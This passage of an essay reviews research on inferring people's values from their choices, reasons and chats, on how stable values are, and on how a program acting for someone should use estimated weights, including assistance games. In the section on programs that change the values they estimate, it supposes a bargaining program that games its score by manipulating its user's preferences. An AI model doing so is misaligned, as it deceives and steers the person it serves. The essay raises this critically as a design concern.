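The first step comes from Scheffler's definition, but the other two go beyond it. His definition concerns what a person takes into account, whether or not she writes it down. A participant who writes one sentence about landscape may also have thought about costs and found them too obvious to mention. In the interview *Death afterlife justice and value*, Scheffler told Marshall that the reasons involved in valuing are "pro tanto", meaning that they count for something but other reasons can outweigh them. So a person can value something and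 still choose against it.

Siebert and colleagues give the example of Alice, who values privacy but shares a photo from a conference because recognition matters more to her on that occasion. Her choice alone would give the wrong idea of her attitude to privacy. They add that if she never treated privacy as relevant to any decision, she probably wouldn't value it. That seems right, but it supports a weaker rule than the one they use, because never considering privacy in a lifetime is much stronger evidence than leaving it out of one sentence.

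The rule also depends on what valuing is. *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) describes Barak, who has become severely depressed. He has stopped making an effort for his partner Abby, responding to her good and bad fortune, and giving her needs any special weight, yet he sincerely says that he values their relationship. On what Jahn and Beck call the surface-account, valuing consists of dispositions to act, feel and deliberate in certain ways, so Barak no longer values the relationship. On the layer-account, valuing is an underlying mental state that represents the relationship as valuable, which he may still have.

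Letting a person's words override her conduct is easier to defend on the layer-account, because her choices and stated reasons are then both evidence of something else, and either could be the better evidence. On the surface-account, a gap between her words and conduct may mean that she values something only to a limited degree, and a program that used only her words would overstate how much she values it.

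### Five ways to rank the values

Siebert and colleagues compared five methods.

| Method | How it ranks a participant's values |
|---|---|
| Choices only | Credits each option's points to every value relevant to that option, and adds them up |
| Reasons only | Counts how often the participant's reasons mention each value |
| Tie-breaking | Starts from the choices-only ranking and, where two values tie, puts a value the participant mentions above one he never mentions |
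| Reasons over choices | Looks for values that his reasons mention but the ranking places below unmentioned ones. For the option concerned, it stops counting the higher-ranked, unmentioned values, then adds up the points again |
| Comparing reasons | If he gives one value as his reason for one option and a different value for another, stops counting each value for the option where he left it out |

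A combined method compares the reasons first, then lets reasons override choices, and finally breaks ties.

Suppose a man gives 50 points to letting inhabitants do it themselves, 30 to large-scale generation and 20 to the market. He explains only the first choice, writing that villagers should decide what goes on their own roofs. An annotator marks this as self-determination.

| Value | Points by choices only | Points after his reason overrides his choices |
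|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 50 + 30 + 20 = 100 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| Nature and landscape | 50 + 30 = 80 | 30 |
| Leadership | 50 + 20 = 70 | 20 |
| Cooperation | 50 + 20 = 70 | 20 |
| Self-determination | 50 | 50 |

Ranked by his choices alone, self-determination comes last, because it is relevant to only one of his three options. But it is the only value he mentions, so the method treats the four values ranked above it as irrelevant to his first choice and subtracts the 50 points each had received from that choice. Self-determination now ties with cost-effectiveness. The combined method breaks the tie in favour of the value he mentioned, so a single sentence moves self-determination from last place to first.

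This result is sensible if he cares about local control and thought about little else. But if he took for granted that the panels should pay for themselves, the method has removed a value that influenced him.

(The printed algorithm for letting reasons override choices goes further than the description in the text. If the man had written that villagers should decide for themselves and could also do it more cheaply, the algorithm would still stop counting cost-effectiveness for that option, because it never checks whether his reasons mention the higher-ranked value. The description suggests that this is a slip.)

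### How closely the rankings matched human readers

To judge the methods, two evaluators who knew the consultation read participants' point allocations and reasons. For pairs of values, they said which one mattered more to the participant, or answered that both mattered equally or that they didn't know. They made 1,047 comparisons, of which 766 remained after the researchers removed the "I do not know" answers.

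The combined method matched the evaluators 3.31 times as often as choices alone did, counting only the comparisons on which the two evaluators agreed. Both had judged the same pair for the same participant 269 times, and they gave the same answer in 122 of these cases (45%). Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.247, which implies that they would have agreed about 27% of the time by chance. The evaluators were informed and had all the evidence, but they often disagreed about what a participant valued more, so the comparisons they agreed on were probably the clearer ones.

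Liscio and colleagues report a ratio of 2.64 instead of 3.31 for what appears to be the same comparison, and don't explain the change. They corrected the entry for cooperation in the table of relevant values and describe a slightly different way of passing results from one method to the next. Either difference could have affected the ratio.

Both ratios make the combined method look better than it would on an ordinary sample, because the researchers drew the pairs from rankings on which the methods diverged and left out the easy cases where all the methods would have agreed. This is a reasonable way to find the better method, but it exaggerates the difference.

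The ratios also show how poorly choices alone performed. No method can match more than 100% of the answers, so a ratio of 3.31 means that choices alone matched at most about 30%, which is about as good as guessing among the three possible answers.

Much of this failure comes from the table of relevant values. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six options, so it receives every point a participant hands out, and the choices-only method therefore ranked it first or tied for first for everyone. The two most popular options, which received about half of the points, count towards all five values equally. If someone divides all her points between these two, the method ranks the five values as equal, whatever her actual priorities.

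A better table could have made choices more informative. For example, leadership appears 349 times in the reasons for having the municipality take the lead, and self-determination appears 35 times, but the table treats both as equally relevant. If the table had reflected these counts, leadership would have ranked first for a participant who gave that option all her points. Siebert and colleagues suggest trying something other than a yes-or-no table. Until someone does, we know only that using reasons improves on a crude reading of choices, not whether it improves on the best possible one.

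The study also provides little evidence for combining choices with reasons. Counting mentions in the reasons, and ignoring the points, did almost as well as the combined method. Letting reasons override choices also worked well on its own, while comparing reasons with one another did slightly worse than choices alone. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that other data would have to confirm the small advantage of the combination.

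On average, leadership ranked highest of the five values when the program used only the reasons residents gave, but lowest, roughly level with self-determination, when it used only their choices. Municipal officials who wanted to know whether residents cared about having someone in charge would therefore get opposite answers from the same consultation, depending on the method.

The participants never saw the estimates, so it is unknown whether they would have recognised their own priorities in the rankings. The evaluators read the same texts from which the annotators had taken the values, so an evaluator who relied mainly on those texts would naturally agree with a method that did the same. Their agreement shows that the method's estimates are close to what people infer from the texts.

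### Asking the most inconsistent participants first

Annotators can't read every reason in a large consultation, so Liscio and colleagues trained RobBERT, a Dutch language model, to recognise the five values. It makes many mistakes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of the values it finds with the share of its findings that are right, was 0.64 out of 1.

If a participant's points and reasons then seem to conflict, the model may have misinterpreted what he wrote, or he may have chosen one thing and defended another. Liscio and colleagues propose asking him whether the program interpreted his reasons correctly. If it did, the program could help him reflect on the conflict, and he could change his points or add to his reasons. The 2020 profiling agent asked questions to choose between tied sets of weights, but this question is also meant to help the participant.

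Not everyone will have time for such questions, so the program should begin with the people whose answers would be most informative. Liscio and colleagues expected these to be the participants whose choices and reasons were least consistent. For each person, their program ranks the values once from choices and once from reasons, then measures the distance between the two rankings. A pair of values adds 2 to the distance if the rankings put them in opposite order, and 1 if only one ranking has them tied. With five values, the distance ranges from 0 to 20.

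In the test, the model first learned from the reasons given by 10% of the participants available for training. In each later round, the program selected the 39 people with the greatest distances and added the correct values for their reasons to the training data. Liscio and colleagues compared this method with picking participants at random and with picking the reasons the model was least certain about.

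The new strategy brought no substantial gain. Under all three strategies, the model nearly reached its best performance after training on about 30% of the reasons, and the estimated rankings improved at about the same rate. With about 15% of the reasons, choosing the most uncertain ones led to slightly worse rankings than the other two strategies, but the difference was too small to support a conclusion.

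One problem is that the distance partly measures how little a person has written. The man in the example has a distance of 13. Of this, 8 comes from the conflict over self-determination, which his choices put last and his reason puts first. The other 5 comes from pairs that his choices rank and his reason doesn't mention. If he had written something that touched on none of the five values, his distance would still be 9, above the average of 8.0, even though nothing he wrote would contradict his choices. Liscio and colleagues found that their strategy tended to select people who had given few reasons. They might have found the people who contradicted themselves by counting only the pairs that a person's choices and reasons rank in opposite orders.

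The test can't show whether questions help people clarify their values, because nobody asked the participants anything. The program looked up the existing annotations and treated them as the participants' answers. Real participants might have corrected the annotators, changed their minds or ignored the question.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Letting reasons override choices assumes that people's reasons had something to do with their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann say every program that infers values from behaviour needs a normative assumption of this kind. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt challenged this particular one in 2001, arguing that moral choices come from intuition rather than reasoning, and that people often find their reasons afterwards.

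Experiments show that people can be unaware of what influenced their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned its position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

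People can also fail to notice when their answers on serious subjects have been changed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg had people fill in a survey on moral issues, then secretly reversed the meaning of some statements they had answered. When reviewing their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one of two reversed statements, and many argued fluently for the opposite of their original answers. A convincing reason therefore does not prove that a person held the view before having to defend it.

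These experiments show that people can invent reasons without noticing, but not how often they do so when nobody is deceiving them. The stockings were identical, so people had no good reason to prefer one pair. Residents who have spent years arguing about wind turbines may know quite well why they oppose them.

The Dutch data can't show whether people chose options for the values they mentioned, or chose for some other reason and then took their justification from the wording of the option. About three quarters of all mentions of leadership came from reasons for the option in which the municipality takes the lead, and a similar share of the mentions of self-determination came from reasons for the option in which inhabitants do it themselves. We would expect this pattern in either case.

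Liscio and colleagues reply that they treat valuing as a process of deliberation that can make public participation more legitimate, and don't aim to model how individuals make moral decisions. This is a good answer for a consultation, because a municipality may reasonably care more about what residents are prepared to defend than about what caused their choices. It is less helpful for a program that has to predict someone's actions or bargain on her behalf.

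Another reply is that an invented reason can still be informative. A woman who has to justify her choice will look for something she regards as a good reason, and on Scheffler's account, part of valuing something is being disposed to treat it as a reason. But she may instead choose something she thinks other people regard as a good reason. For example, someone who wants a lower electricity bill may cite the landscape when she writes to her municipality. A program would then record a norm as one of her values.

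A third possibility is that deliberation shapes values as well as revealing them, as Kenter and colleagues describe in work cited by Liscio and colleagues. A reason that a participant thought of only after dividing her points may not explain how she divided them, but if she comes to accept it, it could still guide her next decision and so help predict it.

The most practical reply is to involve people more. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Values via Hybrid Intelligence*, argue that people are often unaware of how they rank their values, so a program must help them reflect and check its results with them. But if people need help to discover their values, the first sentence they write in an online form may also be unreliable. There is therefore a stronger case for asking people to check the estimates than for always trusting their reasons over their choices.

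Researchers could also test the reasons against behaviour. They could hide the points a participant gave to two of the options and use the remaining data to rank her values. They could then check whether her reasons or her other choices better predict which of the two options she preferred. If the reasons were mostly made up, they should add little to the prediction. Neither the 2022 nor the 2025 paper reports such a test.

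### Language models that read values from conversation

People also reveal their values in ordinary conversation, when nobody has asked them to justify a choice. *AI and My Values* (2026) used a language model to extract people's values from their casual chats with it, then let them judge the result. The model answered questions in the role of each participant. One version used the participant's chats, another used their 19 scores from a Schwartz value survey, and a third, the "Anti-User", played a contrasting version of the participant.

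Participants rated how much the answers were like them. On personal questions, the version based on chats averaged 4.83 and the Anti-User 2.27, so the model had clearly picked up something people recognised in themselves. But the version based on the survey averaged 4.62, so on this measure the conversations added little to the survey's 19 numbers. Some participants found the survey version vague or lacking in nuance, while the chat version inferred concrete details they had never stated.

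The study has an advantage over the Dutch one because participants judged the estimates of their own values. But being more like someone than her opposite is a low standard, since most people would probably prefer even a portrait of an average, well-meaning person to one of their opposite. A stricter test would show each participant a version based on somebody else's chats alongside her own and see whether she could tell which was hers. The contrast also wasn't always clear to participants. Some rated both their own version and the Anti-User highly because each expressed a different side of their outlook.

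The values a person reveals in conversation may also depend on their relationship with the other person. *Value Faces* (2026) has language models rate a person's ten Schwartz values from chat logs in different relationships. During development on 245 conversations, one model, Gemma, often rated a value 1 when it should have used −1, the code for no evidence. The number of 1s fell from 767 to 359 after the researchers added a clearer instruction.

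The same mistake can occur when reasons override choices in the Dutch study. A person who doesn't mention security while chatting with a friend hasn't shown that security is unimportant to her, just as the man who wrote about villagers' roofs hadn't shown that he didn't care about costs. A language model can record that it has no evidence, and the researchers leave such ratings out when they average a person's scores. The method in the Dutch study can't record missing evidence, because a value either counts towards an option or doesn't.

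*Value Faces* also compares how different language models rank a person's values. If the models agree, the result doesn't depend on which of them is used, but they could all be wrong about the person in the same way. Detecting such an error would require asking the person or observing their behaviour.

A larger sample of choices would make it easier to compare what people say with what they do. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), participants fill in a Schwartz questionnaire and then choose actions in 120 scenarios, each action representing a value. The researchers calculate that 107 answers are enough to estimate, with the precision they want, how often a person chooses each value. The Dutch consultation recorded only one division of 100 points per person, so it's not surprising that its researchers learned so little from the choices. But choices in written scenarios are still hypothetical.

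Even a person's own account of her values is an imperfect standard. *Value Portrait* (2025) treats questionnaire scores as the truth about its human participants, while acknowledging that people may not be aware of their own values. Its questionnaire asks how similar each description is to the respondent's own thoughts, rather than whether she agrees with a statement, which should reduce the temptation to pick the answer that sounds best. This wording can't correct for what she doesn't know about herself, and a language model that reproduced her scores perfectly would also reproduce the resulting errors.

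## Whether estimated weights last, carry over and should be acted on

A program that has found the right weights for a player still has to use them later, in other situations and on her behalf. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues write that people's values are relatively stable over their lives. Psychologists have tested this by asking the same people about their values years apart.

### How far values persist

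Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 from 2008 to 2020. They correlated each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. A correlation of 1 would mean an unchanged order. The average was 0.61 and the median 0.70, but a quarter of the people had a correlation below 0.47, and at least one had almost reversed the order.

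They also checked, for each value, whether the people who rated it highest in 2008 still did so in 2020. The average correlation was 0.44. It was 0.47 for universalism, which includes equality and social justice, and 0.38 for power, which includes wealth. Power was the least stable of the nine values, which is a problem for a model built on wealth and fairness.

These correlations overstate how much values change, because people's answers vary even when their values don't. *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale* cites earlier studies in which repeated measurements of Schwartz's values correlated at only about 0.65. In the Dutch data, the average correlation was 0.532 between surveys one year apart and 0.525 between surveys three years apart. Gradual change would have made the second figure much lower than the first, so it can't explain most of the shortfall from 1.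 Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 removes much of the noise and gives a stability of roughly 0.83 over 12 years.

Correlations also miss any change that everyone shares. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used German surveys spanning 18 and 26 years and found that all values change up to the age of 40. The group of values that includes power becomes less important, and the group that includes universalism becomes more important. If a program estimated a woman's *di* at 25 and still used that estimate when she was 40, it would probably be too high, even if she still cared more about wealth than most people her age.

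How long an estimate lasts may depend on how much the value matters to the person. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, measured 20 values in 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart. The average correlation was 0.55 overall but 0.77 around the 80th percentile of importance. For power over resources, it was 0.92 at the 80th percentile and 0.25 at the 20th. A program could thus rely on a strong wish for wealth for longer than on a weak one. (Only 39% of the original participants answered both times, and they were older than those who dropped out.)

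All these studies used questionnaires. They show that people's priorities last fairly well, but not that a weight estimated from bargaining would.

### Preferences made at the moment of choice

Some psychologists doubt that people have stored weights. They think people construct many preferences when they need them, from whatever the situation brings to mind. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a famous example in 1971. Many people chose a bet with a good chance of a modest win over one with a small chance of a large win, but put a higher price on the second bet. A program inferring these people's preferences would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it observed their choices or their prices.

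Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, offer a way to reconcile this with the evidence for stability. They distinguish a value trait, which is how much a value matters to someone in general, from a value state, which is how much it matters in one situation. A person who values benevolence highly won't always act on it, but she will be quick to notice occasions for it. To measure states, they asked 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had just been doing and how important each of nine values had been to them at the time.

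In twenty rounds of the ultimatum game, a player faces nearly the same situation each time. A program could use those rounds to estimate her state very precisely while still having little evidence about the trait.

### From one setting to another

If the weights carry over, general values should predict what people do in particular situations, but they do so only weakly. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) reports that correlations between values and specific moral behaviour in earlier studies did not exceed 0.2 to 0.3, which means values explained at most 4 to 9% of the variation. In the paper's own data, concern for care and fairness was not significantly related to volunteering or to looking after a relative or friend. Four moral values together raised the explained variation in social distancing during the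 pandemic from 8.2% to 10.9%.

They attribute this to context. A civil servant who puts fairness above loyalty may refuse to let a friend skip the usual procedure for a permit. But if the friend and a stranger were drowning and he could save only one, he would save the friend.

Behaviour in games also carries over poorly. In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) had people play seven games in a laboratory, including the ultimatum and dictator games. As the same people left a later session that week, they met a staged situation in which they could give money or help someone. Their choices in the games explained neither what they did in that situation nor how often they said they had helped people in the past. According to *Variability in repeated economic games*, the correlation between choices in games and behaviour outside the laboratory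 was 0.03 in this experiment and 0.14 in the researchers' meta-analysis of other studies. At 0.14, knowing how someone played would reduce the typical error in predicting their behaviour by about 1%.

Some of this weakness comes from comparing single acts. The correlation that researchers observe is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the behaviour)

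where reliability is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, and the reliability is 0.3 for one game decision and 0.1 for one day's behaviour. The observed correlation would be only 0.09. Averaging seven game decisions and fourteen days of behaviour would raise it to 0.34.

In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) had people play three games on seven occasions and report their helpful acts for 14 days. Single acts correlated weakly with the games, but averaging raised the correlation substantially. This suggests that the games measure something lasting about a person. But it mainly helps a program predict her average conduct over many occasions, so it is less useful for important decisions that she makes only once.

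Jiménez-Buedo (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*. Researchers have used the games to measure altruism, generosity and sensitivity to norms, often without defining any of them, and she argues that the results are best understood as local. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, proposers demanded a larger share than Western players do, and responders refused unfair offers less often. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributed this to their limited experience of markets. If he is right, the same demand means different things in different places, and a program can't infer a player's weight for fairness from a demand without knowing how that player understands the game.

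### Dividing an inheritance

Suppose a woman has bargained with strangers, and the program has correctly estimated her *di* as 0.5 and her *vw* as 0.6. Her father then dies and leaves 200,000 for her and her brother to divide. The program assumes that siblings expect an even split. Her value demand is 63.1% of the money, so the formula gives 0.6 × 63.1 + 0.4 × 50, or about 57.9%. The program claims 115,800 for her and leaves her brother 84,200.

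There are several reasons to distrust this figure. As *Preferences and constraints* explains, experimenters usually keep players anonymous to limit concerns about reputation and returned favours. The woman will keep seeing her brother, so those concerns could affect how she treats him. The model also has no weight for his welfare, because she played with strangers she had no particular reason to care about.

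Fairness may also mean something different here. If she nursed their father for three years, she may consider 70% fair, but the program would wrongly attribute that claim to a love of money. If her brother is in debt, she may want him to have 60%, but a model with an even split as the norm never predicts that she will claim less than half.

Better estimates from the game wouldn't solve these problems. The program could treat the 57.9% as a first guess, but it would learn more by asking her what she thinks she and her brother deserve.

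### From what drives her to what to do for her

Even if the weights lasted and carried over, they would only describe her. Getting from that description to a reason for acting takes four steps.

1. The weights correctly describe what drives her behaviour.
2. What drives her behaviour is what she wants.
3. She would stand by those wants if she thought about them.
4. A program acting for her should pursue the wants she stands by.

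Step 2 fails when she follows a norm that she thinks is unjust. Suppose that in her family a daughter inherits half as much as a son, and she goes along with this to avoid a quarrel. With a value demand of 50%, a norm of 33.3% and a *vw* of 0.1, the program would claim 35% for her, or 70,000. The low *vw* correctly describes how much the norm influences her, but it doesn't show whether she approves of it.

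A program could assess the norm separately. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) scores a norm by whether it requires, permits or forbids actions that are good or bad according to a given value. The method helps policymakers choose rules for a society, but the same idea could reveal that she obeys a norm that is unfair by her own standards. The program still shouldn't defy the norm without asking her, because she would have to live with the resulting quarrel.

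A habit she regrets is a problem for step 3. Perhaps she gives in early whenever she bargains because she hates arguments, and is then annoyed with herself for weeks. A program that learned from her behaviour would also give in early, even though it doesn't dread arguments. It should probably bargain the way she wishes she could. But people also regret being firm, and someone may regret her generosity only when the rent is due. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered over different time horizons and argues that it is unclear which layer should have authority.

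Deprivation can undermine step 4. Suppose a player with a value demand of 631 and a *vw* of 0.2 has met only harsh responders, who accepted 500 and refused 520. Under the 2020 formula, she now asks for 534. If she moved to a place where everyone accepted every demand, she would never ask for more than 557, because the old refusal would still hold her norm down. A program that copied her would carry the effects of the harsh treatment into the new place.

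In that example she would still like more. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people who live in lasting deprivation may stop wanting what they can't have. If that happened to her, she might sincerely say that 500 is enough. A program that overruled her would need its own view of what she is owed, and could easily end up making decisions for her that she never asked it to make. It could instead tell her what people elsewhere receive and ask again. If she still says 500 is enough, the case for respecting her answer is much stronger, though not beyond dispute.

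### Staying uncertain and deferring

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning with Ng, gives the best-known defence of learning from behaviour. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes three principles. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should initially be uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them.

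In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model, now usually called an assistance game. In it, a person and a machine share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore has a reason to watch her, ask questions and let her stop it.

Suppose a program could claim 60% of the inheritance. It thinks there is a 60% chance that she would welcome this, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance that she would hate it, which would cost her 20. Making the claim is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the program asks first and she approves only a claim she would welcome, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general,

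E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action to her and E is the average over what the program considers possible. The left side is what the program achieves by letting her decide, and the right side is the best it can do alone. If it were certain about U, the two sides would be equal and it would gain nothing by asking.

If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth 6 − 14*e*, so it is still better than doing nothing unless she is wrong more than 43% of the time.

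This answers much of the worry about regretted habits and unjust norms. When the woman says she wishes she were firmer, or that the family's rule is unfair, her words are also behaviour the program can learn from. It helps less with deprivation, because someone who has stopped wanting more will approve the low claim.

### The case against preferences as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) reject the goal of aligning AI with human preferences. They note that defenders of this goal, such as Russell, already acknowledge many difficulties, including that preferences change, can be antisocial and are hard to infer from behaviour. But they think these difficulties can't be solved while preferences are treated as the foundation of what values are, how we know them or what makes an action right.

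Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference leaves out the reasons behind it. The woman may prefer an even split because she loves her brother or because she fears him, and she would need different help in each case. They also object that some values may have no common scale. If she can't say how much money her father's letters are worth, any number a program assigns them is made up. They further argue that a rational person need not maximise a single score. They propose that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards.

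A lawyer dividing an estate shows the appeal of following a person's wishes within limits. Whatever weights the client's past behaviour might suggest, the lawyer explains the law, won't hide assets from the client's brother, and makes sure that a grieving client understands what she is signing.

Russell's defenders can reply that "preferences" in his sense cover everything a person cares about, including her brother's welfare, her reasons and the kind of person she wants to be. Standards for a role must also come from somewhere, and people's preferences about them seem the natural source. A critic can answer that if the word covers everything, a program can no longer use it to decide whether to serve the habit or the regret. Russell's defenders have a good counterargument, which is that roles can be unjust too. In a family that favours sons, everyone with a say might agree that a good adviser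 upholds the custom.

In practice the two views could work together. An estimate of someone's weights is evidence about how to help her, while the standards of the program's role determine when it must consult her and what it must not do even if she approves. The views conflict when she knowingly wants something that the role forbids, such as hiding assets from her brother. Under Russell's principles, the program would weigh the brother's preferences against hers, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have it apply standards that both siblings could accept.

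### A program that changes the values it estimates

The standard assistance game treats the person's reward as fixed, but a program that deals with someone every day may change what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* argues that people construct preferences partly through such interaction. Designers who judge a system only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences can't tell whether it respects a person's agency or gets her agreement by shaping what she wants.

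Suppose designers score a bargaining program by how close its demands come to what its user wants. She wants to ask for 579, and the program asks for 700. It can get a perfect score by lowering its demand to 579, or by showing her stories about people who got 700 until she wants 700 too. If the score also rewards the money she earns, the second method scores higher.

Small influences could build up. Lake and colleagues suggest that each time people act on a value, they may strengthen it. A program that kept steering a woman towards profitable deals might make wealth matter more to her, detect this in her choices and steer her further, even though its estimates of her values would be accurate at every step.

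Designers could have the program keep using her original weights, but it would ignore changes she had good reasons for. If it always used her latest weights, it would have an incentive to change them. A compromise is to let her weights change without rewarding the program for changes it caused, and to ask her from time to time whether she is happy with how her priorities have changed. This is hard to do well because the program needs an estimate of what she would have wanted without it, and her answers will reflect values it has helped to shape.

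### Acting on an ambiguous estimate

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that acting on the wrong set of values and norms could have serious ethical consequences. But their profiling agent only estimates weights, so it doesn't have to choose how to act when several sets still fit the behaviour.

In one of the sets of weights that fitted the demand of 659 in the earlier example, the player ignores norms, and in another she has a *vw* of 0.3. Among people who expect an even split, the first set implies a demand of 659 and the second a demand of 519. The table shows how far each option would be from what she wants, with the bother of a question counted as 20.

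| Action | Cost if she ignores norms | Cost if her *vw* is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand 659 | 0 | 140 |
| Demand 519 | 140 | 0 |
| Demand 589 | 70 | 70 |
| Ask her, then demand what she says | 20 | 20 |

The program should ask if both sets are equally likely. It can act on the more likely set without asking her if the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 7 (20/140).

When she can't be reached, the program can look for a demand that she would accept under either set. If she tolerates any demand within 75 of her own choice, the first set allows demands from 584 to 734 and the second from 444 to 594, so a demand of 589 is acceptable under both. If she tolerates a difference of only 50, the ranges don't overlap, so no demand is acceptable under both.

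The program should then abstain if waiting does little harm. It can usually leave an inheritance undivided for another month, whereas a wrong division may be impossible to undo. But if an offer expires tonight, abstaining could lose her the whole deal, which may be worse under both sets than a demand that misses her wishes by 70.

Choosing an action that suits every set of weights that fits her behaviour protects her only if one of those sets is right. In the inheritance example, the program would claim at least half under every set, and none allows for the possibility that she wants her brother to have more. The program should therefore ask her before it divides the estate, even if only one set fits everything she has done so far.
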